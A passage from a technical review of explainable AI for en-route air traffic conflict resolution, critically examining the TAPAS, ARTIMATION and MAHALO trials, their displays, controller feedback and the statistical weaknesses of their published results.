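The network then produces a Q-value for each of just over 30 options:

| Type of action | Choices | Duration |
|---|---|---|
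| Turn | 10 or 20 degrees, left or right | 30, 60, 120 or 180 seconds |
| Change speed | 7 knots faster or slower | 30, 60, 120 or 180 seconds |
| Change level | One level up or down | Until the aircraft reaches the level |
| Fly direct | To any of the next four waypoints | Until the aircraft reaches the waypoint |
| Do nothing | | |

Some of these actions achieve little by themselves. A change of 7 knots for three minutes moves an aircraft by about a third of a mile. The duration of a turn also matters a lot. In the earlier example, a 20-degree turn by A gave a CPA of 10.4 miles, but only because A stayed on its new heading until it had passed B. If A turns 20 degrees to pass behind B and returns to its old heading after three minutes, the CPA is 5.4 miles. If it turns the other way for three minutes, to pass in front, the CPA is 2.9 miles and the conflict remains. A controller who reads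 "turn 20 degrees" therefore also needs to know when the aircraft will turn back.

In training, the reward fell for every change of course or speed and for every deviation from the planned exit point. It also fell by 5 for each loss of separation and by 10 for each alert, meaning a conflict only seconds away. Vouros and colleagues don't explain why the penalty for an alert is twice that for an actual loss of separation. The training data came from Barcelona's en-route sectors in 2019 and included the clearances that controllers had given, but the resolver learned by trying out actions, and the reward didn't measure how closely its solutions resembled the controllers'.

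Vouros and colleagues tested the resolver on real traffic from a sector near Barcelona. After training on 36 scenarios, the final version resolved 90% of conflicts in six new ones, with an average of 2.5 instructions per scenario and about a third of a mile of extra flying. An earlier version, trained on 30 scenarios, resolved only 67% in the same test. Six scenarios are too few for either figure to measure the resolver's reliability precisely. The resolver also did not account for differences in what aircraft can do, such as how high they can fly.

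No part of the system explained its choices. Vouros and colleagues left explanation to future work, although they planned to display how much attention the network gave to each nearby flight. They reasoned that in a critical situation controllers have little or no time for detailed explanations, so the system should give them only what they need to assess the situation.

Controllers saw a table that listed, for each conflict, the aircraft and their altitudes, the separation minimum they would break, when the conflict would start and end, the time of the CPA, and any earlier manoeuvre that had caused the conflict. Red bars marked each conflict's severity, which combined how far the aircraft would fall short of the required separation with how fast they were closing. A second table ranked the possible clearances by how likely they were to resolve the conflict. Controllers could hide any column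 they didn't want, and a three-dimensional map also showed the conflict.

Most of this helps a controller predict what will happen, but none of it shows why the resolver ranked one clearance above another.

### Three days with controllers

The controllers in the second trial already knew the airspace, two Madrid sectors above 34,500 feet called Domingo upper and Toledo upper. They worked one sector at a time, with recorded traffic from three days in the summer of 2019. A "pseudo-pilot" played the aircrews over the radio. The controllers worked without the planning colleague who would normally help them. As in the flow trial, the researchers relied on observation, questionnaires and debriefings over three days.

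Valle and colleagues report that the controllers understood the conflicts and the proposed solutions quickly, and needed little or no extra training. The table was at first on a second screen, but the researchers later moved it onto the radar screen. The controllers found this very useful because they didn't want to look away from the traffic. They had little use for the map, which showed nothing that wasn't already on the radar.

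They thought they would need only a few of the fields: which aircraft were in conflict, how long they had, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its flight plan. They wanted to see one solution by default, with the option to look for more. This fits the earlier experience with CORA's lists of solutions.

The controllers sometimes disagreed with the ranking, and wanted the solutions to follow basic rules of their work. For example, the system should not send an aircraft above its maximum altitude, and if one of the aircraft is already due to descend, the system should use that descent. They still tended to accept a clearance they disliked if it resolved the conflict. In MUFASA, by contrast, controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, even though those also resolved the conflict.

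It is hard to conclude much from this difference because neither Valle and colleagues nor Kravaris and colleagues report how many people took part, how they answered the questionnaires or how many solutions they accepted. Kravaris and colleagues say that the number of flow managers limited them to a qualitative analysis, so the group was presumably small. A "tendency" to accept solutions could mean 60% of them or 95%, and could come from a handful of people from the same organisation. The European Commission's CORDIS page on the project, *Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System*, lists a separate validation report meant to bring together the results of both trials.

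### Could controllers still take over?

The controllers thought levels 1 and 2 were workable but were divided about level 3. Many feared that if they only monitored the system, they would gradually lose the skill to take over when it failed. They said a level 3 system would need to warn them when it malfunctioned, and they would need enough training to regain control.

The system malfunctioned in some level 3 exercises. Each time, the controller noticed the problem, took over and resolved the remaining conflicts. The controllers could evidently still follow the traffic while the system was in charge, which is reassuring about the display.

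But the result is very weak evidence about their fear, which concerns controllers who have done little except monitor for years. The participants handled traffic by hand in their everyday jobs and had spent at most a few days monitoring the prototype. Valle and colleagues say they expected the result because the participants were well trained, and they call for more research before anyone accepts level 3 for conflict resolution. They don't describe the malfunctions or how long controllers took to notice them. Controllers would easily notice a system that stopped working altogether, but could find it much harder to notice one that kept giving plausible but slightly wrong clearances.

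### Does reliability matter more than explanation?

Valle and colleagues draw their conclusion most firmly for conflict resolution. They say controllers need accurate solutions that work well, and little or no explanation beyond what the table and ranking already gave them.

The controllers never had any explanations to judge, so the trial couldn't show whether explanations help. To find out, the researchers would have had to give the same resolver to controllers with and without explanations and compare the results. The controllers did say that, with so little time, more information wouldn't necessarily have improved their understanding. Their opinion deserves some weight because they know the job, but people can't easily judge the value of something they haven't tried. It also matches what Vouros and colleagues had assumed when they designed the system, so the trial was a weak test of that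 assumption.

The flow managers did have explanations, and their behaviour gives the conclusion some support, because they mostly stopped using the explanations once they understood how the system worked. But they went back to them when a solution was complex, and Kravaris and colleagues think explanations help to build trust in the quality of solutions in the first place. The explanations were also long lists of conditions for single steps, so the managers may have lost interest in that kind of explanation rather than in explanations generally. Their request for more aggregated explanations suggests this.

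Official accounts of the project don't agree either. After the flow trial, SESAR JU wrote that the results had helped to confirm explainability as "a key element" in developing trust. In its project summary, *TAPAS*, it wrote that a controller needs a deeper understanding of the system's solutions than someone whose work isn't safety-critical. Valle and colleagues, however, found that controllers wanted less explanation than flow managers. Cordero, one of the researchers in both trials, takes a middle position. CORDIS quotes him as saying that some moves are self-explanatory and others need a lot of explanation, but that past a certain point explanations become too complex to add anything and users "simply have to trust the underlying logic".

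These positions are easier to reconcile if controllers need different things at different times. Valle and colleagues found that users appreciated explanations in training and rarely looked at them afterwards. A controller could study the resolver's typical behaviour and weaknesses in the classroom, then work from a short table on duty. This would give controllers a deeper understanding without taking up time during a conflict. But TAPAS didn't test such a course, and the conflict resolver had no explanations to teach from.

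Reliability is probably necessary. Valle and colleagues observe that trust takes a long time to build and that a single bad failure can quickly destroy it. No explanation will make controllers want a manoeuvre that doesn't work. But controllers still need explanations, because they have to recognise when a generally reliable system is wrong. The TAPAS table was a weak safeguard against such errors because its forecasts came from the same system as the advice, and that system didn't account for each aircraft's performance limits. If it advised an aircraft to climb beyond its maximum altitude, the table could show a safe separation that the aircraft would never achieve. The controllers knew enough about aircraft to object, but nothing on the display showed that the resolver had left performance out.

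A later article on the resolver, *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers* (2024), names it ResoLver and reports that controllers validated its solutions and its "operational transparency" in realistic simulations. "Operational transparency" describes what the Madrid controllers did endorse, a clear account of the traffic and of what each manoeuvre would do.

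## ARTIMATION: heat maps and storyboards compared with a bare solution (2021 to 2024)

ARTIMATION showed people solutions to conflicts with and without an explanation, to test what TAPAS had left open. However, its resolver was a genetic algorithm, which searches for a solution to each conflict and does not learn from data.

The project used machine learning in a separate tool that predicted flight delays, not in the conflict tool. According to CORDIS's *TRANSPARENT ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AND AUTOMATION TO AIR TRAFFIC MANAGEMENT SYSTEMS*, the delay tool used EUROCONTROL data, and its explanations came from LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The difference is easy to miss because Hurter and colleagues put "machine learning" in the title of their 2024 paper, the main account of the conflict trial, and sometimes use the term for the resolver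 when they report what participants said about it.

A genetic algorithm is easier to explain than a neural network in one respect, because it tries many solutions that a program can record. ARTIMATION could therefore build its explanations from solutions the resolver had tried, whereas the TAPAS team had to train a second model to imitate the first.

### How the algorithm searches

The algorithm works on a collection of candidate solutions, called a population. Each candidate is a complete set of trajectories for the aircraft involved. Some aircraft keep their planned paths, while others turn off at one point and back at another. The algorithm scores every candidate on three criteria:

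- how long any conflicts last
- how long the trajectories are
- how many changes of direction the controller would have to order

It then keeps mostly the best candidates, plus a few that score worse so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of solution. From these it makes new candidates in two ways. Crossover combines parts of two candidates, for example by taking aircraft A's path from one and aircraft B's path from the other. Mutation makes a random change to a candidate, such as moving a turning point. The algorithm scores the new population and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. The result is usually good but not guaranteed to be the best possible.

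Which solution the algorithm chooses depends on how it weighs the three criteria. In the earlier example, aircraft A and B are each 60 miles from the point where their tracks cross. If A turns 20 degrees to pass behind B, then turns back at the same angle once they have passed, its flight is about 5.5 miles longer and the controller gives two instructions. If both aircraft instead turn 10 degrees in the same direction, they pass the same distance apart, about 10 miles. This adds 1.8 miles to each flight, or 3.6 miles in total, but takes four instructions. The algorithm will choose the first solution if its scoring penalizes two extra instructions more than 1.9 extra miles of flying, and the second if it penalizes them less.

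Hurter and colleagues don't say how the algorithm weighs instructions against distance. A controller would need this information to understand why the algorithm turned only A, but none of the three displays included it.

### The three displays

The simplest display, which the researchers call "Black Box", shows only the solution. Each aircraft's path has its own colour, and the instructions appear along the path in the order the controller should give them. The display also shows the smallest distance between the aircraft. A controller can therefore see what will happen if the aircraft follow the advice, but not why the algorithm chose it.

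The heat map puts coloured areas on top of that solution. The program makes it from the trajectories that the algorithm tried:

1. For each aircraft, it sorts the trajectories into good and bad ones. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, a later analysis of the same trial, give the dividing line as 7 miles of separation, which is 2 miles more than the usual minimum.
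2. It blurs each trajectory into a soft-edged band, using a bell-shaped curve that is highest on the path itself and fades to either side.
3. It adds the bands together, so that places crossed by many trajectories get high totals.
4. It outlines the areas with high totals, in green for good trajectories and red for bad ones.

Hurter and colleagues give an example with three aircraft. The map shows that one of them, AFR3218, can either continue or turn left, while the other two have to turn left. It also shows how long the controller can wait before turning each aircraft, because the green area ends where a turn would come too late.

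The heat map mainly shows what else the controller could do. It also partly explains the advice, because a controller who wonders why an aircraft can't go straight on will see red ahead of it. But if several paths are green, the map doesn't show why the algorithm chose one over the others.

The heat map is also harder to read than it looks. Whether a path is good depends on what the other aircraft do, so the green and red areas can overlap. Cartocci and colleagues explain that an aircraft can use an overlapping area if the other aircraft changes its path enough. A controller therefore can't assume that any green path for aircraft A is safe with any green path for aircraft B. The colours also depend on where the algorithm searched. It builds on candidates that already score well, so it may hardly have tried some safe areas.

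The third display, the storyboard, shows up to three things: a timeline with a picture of the traffic at each step of the solution, an alternative solution that works but is less efficient, and a "limit solution", which is what the controller would have to do if they didn't act right away. The limit solution shows how long the decision can wait. The alternative comes closest to giving a reason for the advice, but there is only one alternative, and the only reason given is that it scored worse.

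None of the displays explains how the algorithm works in general. A few lines of text about its three criteria would have explained this better than either of the more elaborate displays.

### The trial in Toulouse

The researchers tested the displays in 2022 at the aviation school ENAC with 21 people, who were either experts or students. The experts were seven instructors and four former controllers who had moved into research or training. They averaged 15 years' experience, and all but two had worked in en-route control. The students were about to leave ENAC for their first control centre.

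The researchers based the scenarios on a recording of traffic from 2016, placed it in a fictional sector that a training centre had designed, and altered it to create conflicts. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and asked three controllers to check the difficulty. Each scenario had four steps:

1. The participant watched a video of the traffic for 45 seconds.
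2. One of the displays appeared for up to 60 seconds. The participant could move on after 30.
3. The participant drew the solution he or she wanted to use.
4. The participant rated how well he or she understood the solution and said whether he or she agreed with it.

Each participant used all three displays, with three scenarios for each. The first scenario on each display was a warm-up, and the researchers analysed the other two. They varied the order of the displays and the scenarios paired with each, so that tiredness or an easy conflict wouldn't favour one display. After each display, participants also rated its usability, their trust in it and other qualities.

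This design allows the displays to be compared within the same group of people. But it can't show how quickly controllers understand each display, because someone who understood the bare solution in three seconds still had to look at it for 30 seconds. The drawings could have shown how often people adopted the algorithm's solution and whether explanations changed this, but neither Hurter and colleagues nor Cartocci and colleagues report such a comparison. The published results consist of opinions and brain signals, and Cartocci and colleagues list the lack of data on speed, accuracy and errors among the study's limitations.

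### Experts preferred the bare solution

The table gives the main results from Hurter and colleagues' analysis of the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually treat a value below .05 as significant.

| Measure | Difference between displays | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Bare solution higher than storyboard (p = .030) | Students higher (p = .018) |
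| Acceptability | Bare solution higher than heat map (p = .033) and storyboard (p < .001) | Students higher (p < .001) |
| Usability | Bare solution higher than storyboard (p = .049) | Students higher (p < .001) |
| Trust | None significant | Students higher (p = .009) |

Acceptability here combines participants' ratings of whether they would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked its interface. It doesn't measure how often they accepted the advice.

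Three of the differences between displays are only just significant, and with so many comparisons one or two could be due to chance. The evidence for the storyboard's low acceptability is much stronger. No result in the table favours either explanation over the bare solution.

The experts accounted for most of the difference in acceptability. They rated the bare solution more acceptable than the heat map (p = .021) and the storyboard (p = .002), while the students' ratings of the three displays didn't differ significantly. In the debriefings, all 11 experts preferred the bare solution, although one also liked the idea of the heat map.

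The students' preferences are less clear. Six of the ten favoured the bare solution for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard, but Hurter and colleagues also write that students generally favoured the heat map for its visual appeal. Perhaps some thought the heat map looked best but would rather work with something simpler.

Students rated all three displays as more acceptable than the experts did, so they seem to have been more open to the tool in general, not only to explanations. Hurter and colleagues suggest that experts are attached to the tools they know. In the debriefings, experts tended to judge the algorithm's solution against their own, whereas students gave the two equal weight. The students may also have been less able to spot flaws in a solution. They rated their understanding higher than the experts rated theirs, despite having far less experience of conflicts,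 so a high rating may partly reflect confidence.

Participants' agreement with the solutions was the closest thing to a measure of acceptance, but the published result is incomplete. Students agreed more often than experts, especially when they used the heat map. The sentence comparing the two groups breaks off after giving a figure of 90 for the students, so the experts' figure is missing.

### Whose scores are in the tables?

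Hurter and colleagues' report of the trial has two larger problems. One is that the abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section lists 11 experts and 10 students. The methods section is almost certainly right, because its numbers match those in the debriefings, and Cartocci and colleagues give the same numbers with details of each group.

The second problem is that the tables of average ratings appear to cover all 21 participants, but the averages fit a group of nine better. The highest average is 4.56. Participants gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, so an average over 21 people must be a multiple of one twenty-first, and the nearest possible values are 4.52 and 4.57. Ten or eleven people couldn't produce 4.56 either, but nine could, with ratings that add up to 41. Of the 45 averages for individual displays, 43 match multiples of one ninth.

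The nine people were experts. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, published preliminary results from nine experts tested that July, and their averages reappear in the 2024 tables with two exceptions. One of these, 2.23, looks like a misprint because the earlier paper gives 2.33. However, the earlier paper's methods section describes 16 participants aged 21 to 29, who can't be the nine experts because each expert had more than ten years' experience.

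The 2024 paper's statistical tests seem to cover everyone, so its tables and tests describe different groups. The project's validation report, D6.2, might settle the remaining questions. ARTIMATION (2022) created a public record for it in December 2022 but restricted access to the file, so outside readers can't compare the figures.

These are some of the nine experts' average ratings, with the misprint corrected:

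| Statement | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
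| The tool improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

The third and fourth rows are the most revealing. The heat map and the storyboard were meant to show why the algorithm had chosen a solution, but the experts said they understood this just as well without them, and the explanations only made the solution itself seem harder to understand.

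One possible reason is that experts guess at the reasoning as soon as they see the solution, as controllers had to in MUFASA. Such a guess may be wrong, and the questionnaire couldn't detect this because participants only reported whether they understood. A better test would be to ask them what the algorithm would do in a new conflict. Hurter and colleagues describe the ability to anticipate a system's output as a higher level of transparency, and say they designed their displays only for the basic level, which is describing the system.

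Hurter and colleagues combined the two statements about understanding into one score, which differed significantly between the bare solution and the storyboard. For the nine experts at least, nearly all of the difference came from the first statement, about how easy the solution was to understand. The result is therefore better evidence that the storyboard was hard to read than that it failed to convey reasons.

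The rows on confidence and awareness only weakly support the 2022 conclusion by Hurter and colleagues that more explanation increases both trust and situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what the traffic is doing and will do next. The averages for awareness correspond to totals of 27, 28 and 29 points from nine people, so a single expert changing one answer by two points could have produced the whole difference. In the later analysis of all 21 participants, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

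### What the brain signals add

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps (EEG), in the hope of catching reactions that questionnaires miss. They measured acceptance with an approach-withdrawal index:

Index = alpha activity at the right front of the head − alpha activity at the left front

Alpha waves cycle about 10 times a second and usually weaken where the brain is more active. The theory behind the index links activity at the left front of the brain with being drawn towards something, and activity at the right front with avoiding it. If the right side is less active than the left, its alpha waves are stronger and the index is positive, which the researchers interpret as acceptance. The exact alpha frequency varies from person to person, so they first measured it by recording each participant for a minute with eyes closed.

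The index was highest for the heat map among students and for the storyboard among experts, although all the experts had said they preferred the bare solution. Hurter and colleagues suggest that familiarity with displays like the bare solution biased the experts' stated opinions, while the index measured an instinctive reaction free of this bias.

The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the storyboard and the bare solution in the experts' index has a p-value of .088, so if the two displays had the same effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 9 experiments out of 100. There were six possible comparisons, three for each group. If they were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 42%. They aren't fully independent, and the published value may already be corrected for the number of comparisons,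 but the result is at best a reason to run the experiment again. Hurter and colleagues call it a trend.

Even a solid result would be hard to interpret, because people may be drawn to a picture because it is new or colourful and still be right that they couldn't use it at work. The experts' considered opinion deserves more weight here, since it took account of what they would be doing when they saw the picture.

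In their 2026 paper, Cartocci and colleagues omit the storyboard and compare only the heat map with the bare solution. They report that the heat map reduced mental workload (p = .034). Their workload index divides theta brain activity at the front of the head, which increases with mental effort, by alpha activity further back, which decreases. The display accounted for only 1.6% of the total variation in this index because people differed so much from one another, but it accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individuals.

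The lower reading for the heat map seems to conflict with the debriefings, in which participants said the explanations would take longer to analyse and could add to their workload. Both could be true, since participants had up to a minute to study one conflict with no other traffic to manage, and the heat map may have saved them some thinking in those conditions. Or they may have put less effort into it because they found it confusing. Without a record of how well they resolved the conflicts, the lower reading could mean either.

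Cartocci and colleagues also report that people were more willing to use the heat map than the bare solution (p = .048). This contradicts the 2024 paper, which found the bare solution significantly more acceptable. Both papers describe the same 21 people, and their measures combine the same two statements. In the preliminary results, the nine experts' combined rating was 2.5 for the heat map and 3.5 for the bare solution. The whole group could favour the heat map only if the other twelve participants preferred it by more than three-quarters of a point on average. Ten of those twelve were students, whose ratings didn't differ significantly between the displays.

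One of the two papers must have the direction wrong, unless they used different answers. The preliminary ratings and the debriefings both suggest that it is the 2026 paper, so its abstract is unreliable when it says that visual explanations made users more willing to adopt the system.

### "One second to understand"

The debriefings explain the experts' preference better than the ratings do. Their main objection to the heat maps and storyboards was the time needed to read them. One expert said controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". That may be an exaggeration, but a controller handling a whole sector can't spend 30 seconds on one picture. The experts said the bare solution let them decide faster.

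They also objected that the coloured areas cluttered the radar picture, making it hard to see the aircraft's paths or to tell which aircraft were in conflict. Red was a poor choice because to controllers it normally means they must act immediately. The experts thought the storyboard would need a second screen or some kind of augmented reality, and neither seemed suitable for en-route work. Participants feared that studying the storyboard would cause cognitive tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on one thing that they miss what is happening elsewhere.

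These complaints are partly about the design. A clearer heat map in other colours might have scored better, so the trial doesn't show that every explanation would do worse than none. The bare solution also had the advantage of resembling tools the participants already used. The two explanations were new to them, and each came with little training and a single warm-up scenario. Hurter and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their explanations were dense and might need longer training.

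Some participants did find the heat map useful, because it left them free to choose their own solution and to allow for things the algorithm didn't consider, such as turbulence. One said a coloured area was easier to remember than a number of degrees. But they also said the heat map took longer to analyse when the conflict was complex.

This is awkward, because they most wanted help with complex conflicts. Four of the nine experts in the preliminary group said the advice was no use for a conflict between two aircraft, which they could presumably resolve without it. They thought it could be useful with three or more aircraft, or when they were very busy. Controllers would therefore have the least time to read an explanation when the advice was useful.

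Participants also had difficulty when the advice differed from their own plan. Most thought the algorithm's solutions were good, but said that a different solution made them think twice or doubt their own. Students mentioned this most often. One experienced controller was reluctant to accept anyone else's solution because he might then be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly if something went wrong.

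The experts attributed part of the mismatch to their practice of sometimes moving several aircraft a little so as not to penalise one flight too heavily. The algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft, as one would expect if it counts every change of direction against a solution. The experts said they were unsure what criteria it used, and neither the heat map nor the storyboard could have shown them. Knowing the criteria might have helped them predict when they would disagree with the algorithm, though they might still have preferred to share the detour between flights.

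Hurter and colleagues suggest two ways round this. The system could offer several solutions that balance the criteria differently, although controllers who tested CORA's lists spent a lot of time searching through them. It could also adapt to the individual controller. One participant liked the idea of a personal profile that loads when a controller sits down to work.

### Explanations in the classroom

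Hurter and colleagues recommend against giving explanations when a controller has to decide quickly. They would use explanations in training, in planning, and after an incident to find out why the system behaved unexpectedly. Participants said they needed to trust a tool before using it on duty, and that they could build this trust in training or debriefings. In this scheme, trainees would begin with detailed displays that show how the system reaches its solutions. Once they understood its behavior and limits, they would use the bare solution for live traffic, with more detail available on request.

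The proposal is plausible, and it fits the way the flow managers in TAPAS used their explanations. Some participants also saw a broader use for the tool, in which an instructor could show a class several solutions to one conflict and discuss why different controllers, or different criteria, would favour each. Participants did not agree on which display would be best for this.

But the trial didn't test training. CORDIS states that the project's method "was successful in reducing the training duration", yet none of the published trial results give training times. The evidence for the proposal consists of what participants said they would find useful, after a session of at most two hours.

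Two experts also warned that trainees who use such a tool too early could copy its strategy before they have developed one of their own. These trainees would then probably find its advice easy to accept, but would be less able to tell when it was wrong.

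## MAHALO: how its personal, group and optimised advisories were made and shown (2020 to 2022)

Participants in ARTIMATION had trouble with advice that differed from their own plans, and the explanations they saw did little to help. MAHALO, the third of the SESAR projects, studied two possible remedies together: matching the advice to the controller and showing more of the basis for it. The question on its website is whether engineers should develop automation that is "conformal to the human", "transparent to the human", or both.

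The researchers needed advisories in each controller's own style, advisories that ignored that style, and several ways of displaying them. They planned to train a machine-learning system on controllers' solutions and eye movements, but this only partly worked. A neural network learned to imitate the controllers as a group, and a learning program chose the main settings for the optimised advisories. But the personal advisories, which mattered most to the comparison, didn't come from a trained network.

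### Four combinations

Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, set out the possible combinations of conformance and transparency:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid AI": strange advice, and the controller can't tell why | "Peculiar AI": strange advice, but the controller can tell why |
| High conformance | "Confusing AI": the right advice, but the controller can't tell why | "Perfect AI": the right advice, and the controller can tell why |

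A resolver that improves on controllers will often give unexpected advice, the kind that Westin and colleagues expected transparency to help with most. "Peculiar AI" may therefore be the most useful of the four, although this is hard to see from the labels, in which "right" means only that the advice matches the controller's own solution.

### Drawing a solution space diagram

In MAHALO, the neural network learned from pictures of the solution space diagram, which was also part of what controllers saw. The diagram is easiest to understand by drawing one for aircraft A and B from the earlier example, which are 60 miles apart and flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at 60 degrees.

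1. Mark A and B on a map and draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B. A must stay out of this circle.
2. From A, draw the two lines that just touch the circle. They form a narrow wedge that reaches 4.8 degrees to either side of B, because the sine of 4.8 degrees is 5/60. If A's velocity relative to B points into the wedge, A will enter the circle.
3. A controller can't choose A's relative velocity directly, only its actual velocity, which is the relative velocity plus B's velocity. So slide the whole wedge along B's velocity arrow until its point sits at the arrow's tip. It now covers every actual velocity of A that would lead to a conflict.
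4. Draw two circles centred on A, one for the slowest speed it can fly and one for the fastest. A can only fly at velocities in the ring between them. The part of the ring inside the wedge is the forbidden zone, and the rest is free.

Each point in the ring stands for a heading and a speed. The direction from the centre gives the heading, and the distance from the centre gives the speed. To find a safe heading at A's present speed, start at the tip of A's velocity arrow and follow a circle round the centre until it leaves the wedge. This happens after 9.6 degrees in either direction, the same answer as the formula gave. (The wedge reaches only 4.8 degrees to either side, but its point lies on the same circle because B flies at the same speed as A, and an angle measured from a point on a circle is half the angle measured from the centre.)

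Moving the tip of A's arrow straight in or out changes A's speed but not its heading. A would have to slow to about 436 knots or speed up to about 529 to leave the wedge. If A can only fly between 440 and 500 knots at that level, both speeds lie outside the ring, and the controller can see that changing speed alone won't be enough.

Every other nearby aircraft adds its own wedge. *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that colours each wedge by how soon the CPA will come: red for less than a minute, orange for one to two minutes and grey for longer. B's wedge would be grey, since the CPA is seven and a half minutes away. A blue line shows the direction of A's exit from the sector.

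The diagram leaves out changes of level, which *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* calls the most common way to resolve en-route conflicts. It also covers only one step ahead, so it marks the headings that avoid a conflict if the aircraft stays on them but does not show when the aircraft can turn back.

### Learning one person's habits from pictures

MAHALO's network built on one that van Rooijen and colleagues had used to predict what an individual would do. Theirs was a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. Their network slides small grids of weights, each two pixels by two, across the picture. Each grid produces high numbers where the pixels fit a simple pattern, such as an edge or a corner. Later layers combine these patterns into larger shapes, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible answer.

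The researchers collected training data from twelve university staff and students who controlled simulated traffic. None was a professional controller, though some had taken a five-day course. Each person completed four 20-minute runs, each with ten planned conflicts, and all the aircraft flew at the same level. The program saved every command with the solution space diagram of the aircraft concerned.

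For each person, the researchers then trained three networks on the first three runs. The first predicted the type of command (a new heading, a new speed or a direct route to a waypoint), the second its direction and the third its size. The researchers tested the networks on the fourth run.

They scored the networks on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance. A network that always predicts the most common command scores 0, which avoids the problem with the TAPAS decision trees. The average scores were 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type.

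van Rooijen and colleagues also wanted to know whether people differed enough for personal networks to be worthwhile. They therefore trained general networks on commands from the whole group. The personal networks scored 0.08 higher on average, a statistically significant difference (p = .02). It varied a lot between people, though. Participant 1's networks scored 0.72 on that person's own commands but only 0.37 on average on everyone else's, while two participants' networks did about as well as the general ones or worse.

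Each general network had only as many training examples as a personal network. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of personal data, but it put the general networks at a disadvantage. In practice, anyone building a general network would use all twelve people's examples, and the extra data might have closed the gap of 0.08.

Personal networks also did better for more consistent people, with a correlation of 0.75. However, for the type and direction of commands, the researchers measured consistency by how often a person made their most common choice. Someone who turned aircraft left in half the conflicts would count as inconsistent, even if they always turned left in the same circumstances.

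The participants never saw the predictions, so the study couldn't test whether people would accept them as advice. A follow-up at Delft, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, improved the predictions with a revised network that gave an exact number instead of a category.

### Why the personal networks failed

MAHALO's network took as input an image, 128 pixels wide and 64 high, of the top half of a solution space diagram, rotated so that the aircraft's current heading pointed straight up. The researchers left out the bottom half because it slowed training without improving the predictions.

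The network had to match each picture to one of sixteen labels, each a range of heading change up to 45 degrees left or right. On each side, the first range ran from 1 to 10 degrees, and seven more followed in steps of 5. The example label that Westin and colleagues give also names the aircraft ("aircraft A, 11-15 degrees"). The sixteen ranges cover only one aircraft, so a conflict between two would presumably need two sets of labels.

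Controllers in Italy and Sweden produced the training data by each resolving 36 conflicts by hand in a preliminary test. The Italian group network was trained on 720 examples, and the network for the Swedish trial on 1,296 from both countries. These totals fit Bonelli and colleagues' count of 20 controllers in the first trial and 16 in the second, although Westin and colleagues count 34 in all.

This was enough for the group networks but not for networks trained on one person. Each controller's 36 examples averaged about two for each of the sixteen labels. Van Rooijen and colleagues had similarly few conflicts per person, but each of their networks had only two or three possible answers.

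The 36 examples weren't very varied either, because each controller had worked through the same six scenarios six times. Most controllers changed the aircraft they turned, the direction or the separation from one repetition to the next. A network might therefore have been trained on six similar pictures with several different answers. Westin and colleagues report that they abandoned the personal networks because the networks learned unstably and performed inadequately.

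Instead, the researchers looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Suppose a controller turned A right by 15 to 20 degrees in five of the six, usually about a minute into the scenario. That controller's personal advisory might be to turn A right by 15 or 20 degrees at about the same time. Westin and colleagues call the results synthetic personal models. They don't explain what they did when a controller had turned A three times and B three times.

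In one way, this improved on MUFASA, which had replayed a single earlier solution, because a pattern drawn from six solutions is more likely to reflect a habit than a passing choice. But the pattern doesn't show how the controller would resolve any other conflict. The researchers could use it only because the main experiment repeated two of the six scenarios from the preliminary test.

Other accounts of the project can give a different impression. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* says that machine learning built the group and optimal models while a "synthetic approach" built the personal ones, but also describes MAHALO as a system that learns from the individual operator. Bonelli and colleagues, who wrote before the second trial had finished, call the personal advisories exact replays of the controller's own solutions. SESAR JU says that the system also learned from physiological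 data, but Westin and colleagues don't mention such data when they describe the models.

The account by Westin and colleagues is probably right, because it is the most detailed and agrees with CORDIS's description of how the researchers built each model. Even if the advisories were replays, they would not have come from a trained network.

The group advisories did come from a trained network, but the main experiment was an easy test of it because both conflicts had also been in the training data, with about 120 examples of each in Italy and 216 by the time of the Swedish trial. Simply picking the most common solution to each conflict might have produced much the same advice. It is unknown whether the network could have handled an unfamiliar conflict.

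All the advisories also had the same form, a single heading change for one aircraft. According to CORDIS, this didn't suit controllers who resolved a conflict by turning both aircraft slightly, as some of ARTIMATION's experts liked to do. It also couldn't suit anyone who preferred a change of level. So even a "personal" advisory could propose a type of solution the controller wouldn't have chosen.

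### Fixed geometry with learned settings

The optimised advisories came from the modified voltage potential method and used no data from controllers. The method uses geometry to find a change of course that keeps aircraft far enough apart. It works by analogy with electric charges. Other aircraft repel the one being steered, as like charges would, and its destination attracts it, as an opposite charge would.

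The method requires a target separation and a setting for how far ahead it looks, which determines how early it acts. MAHALO used reinforcement learning to choose these two values, which engineers usually fix in advance.

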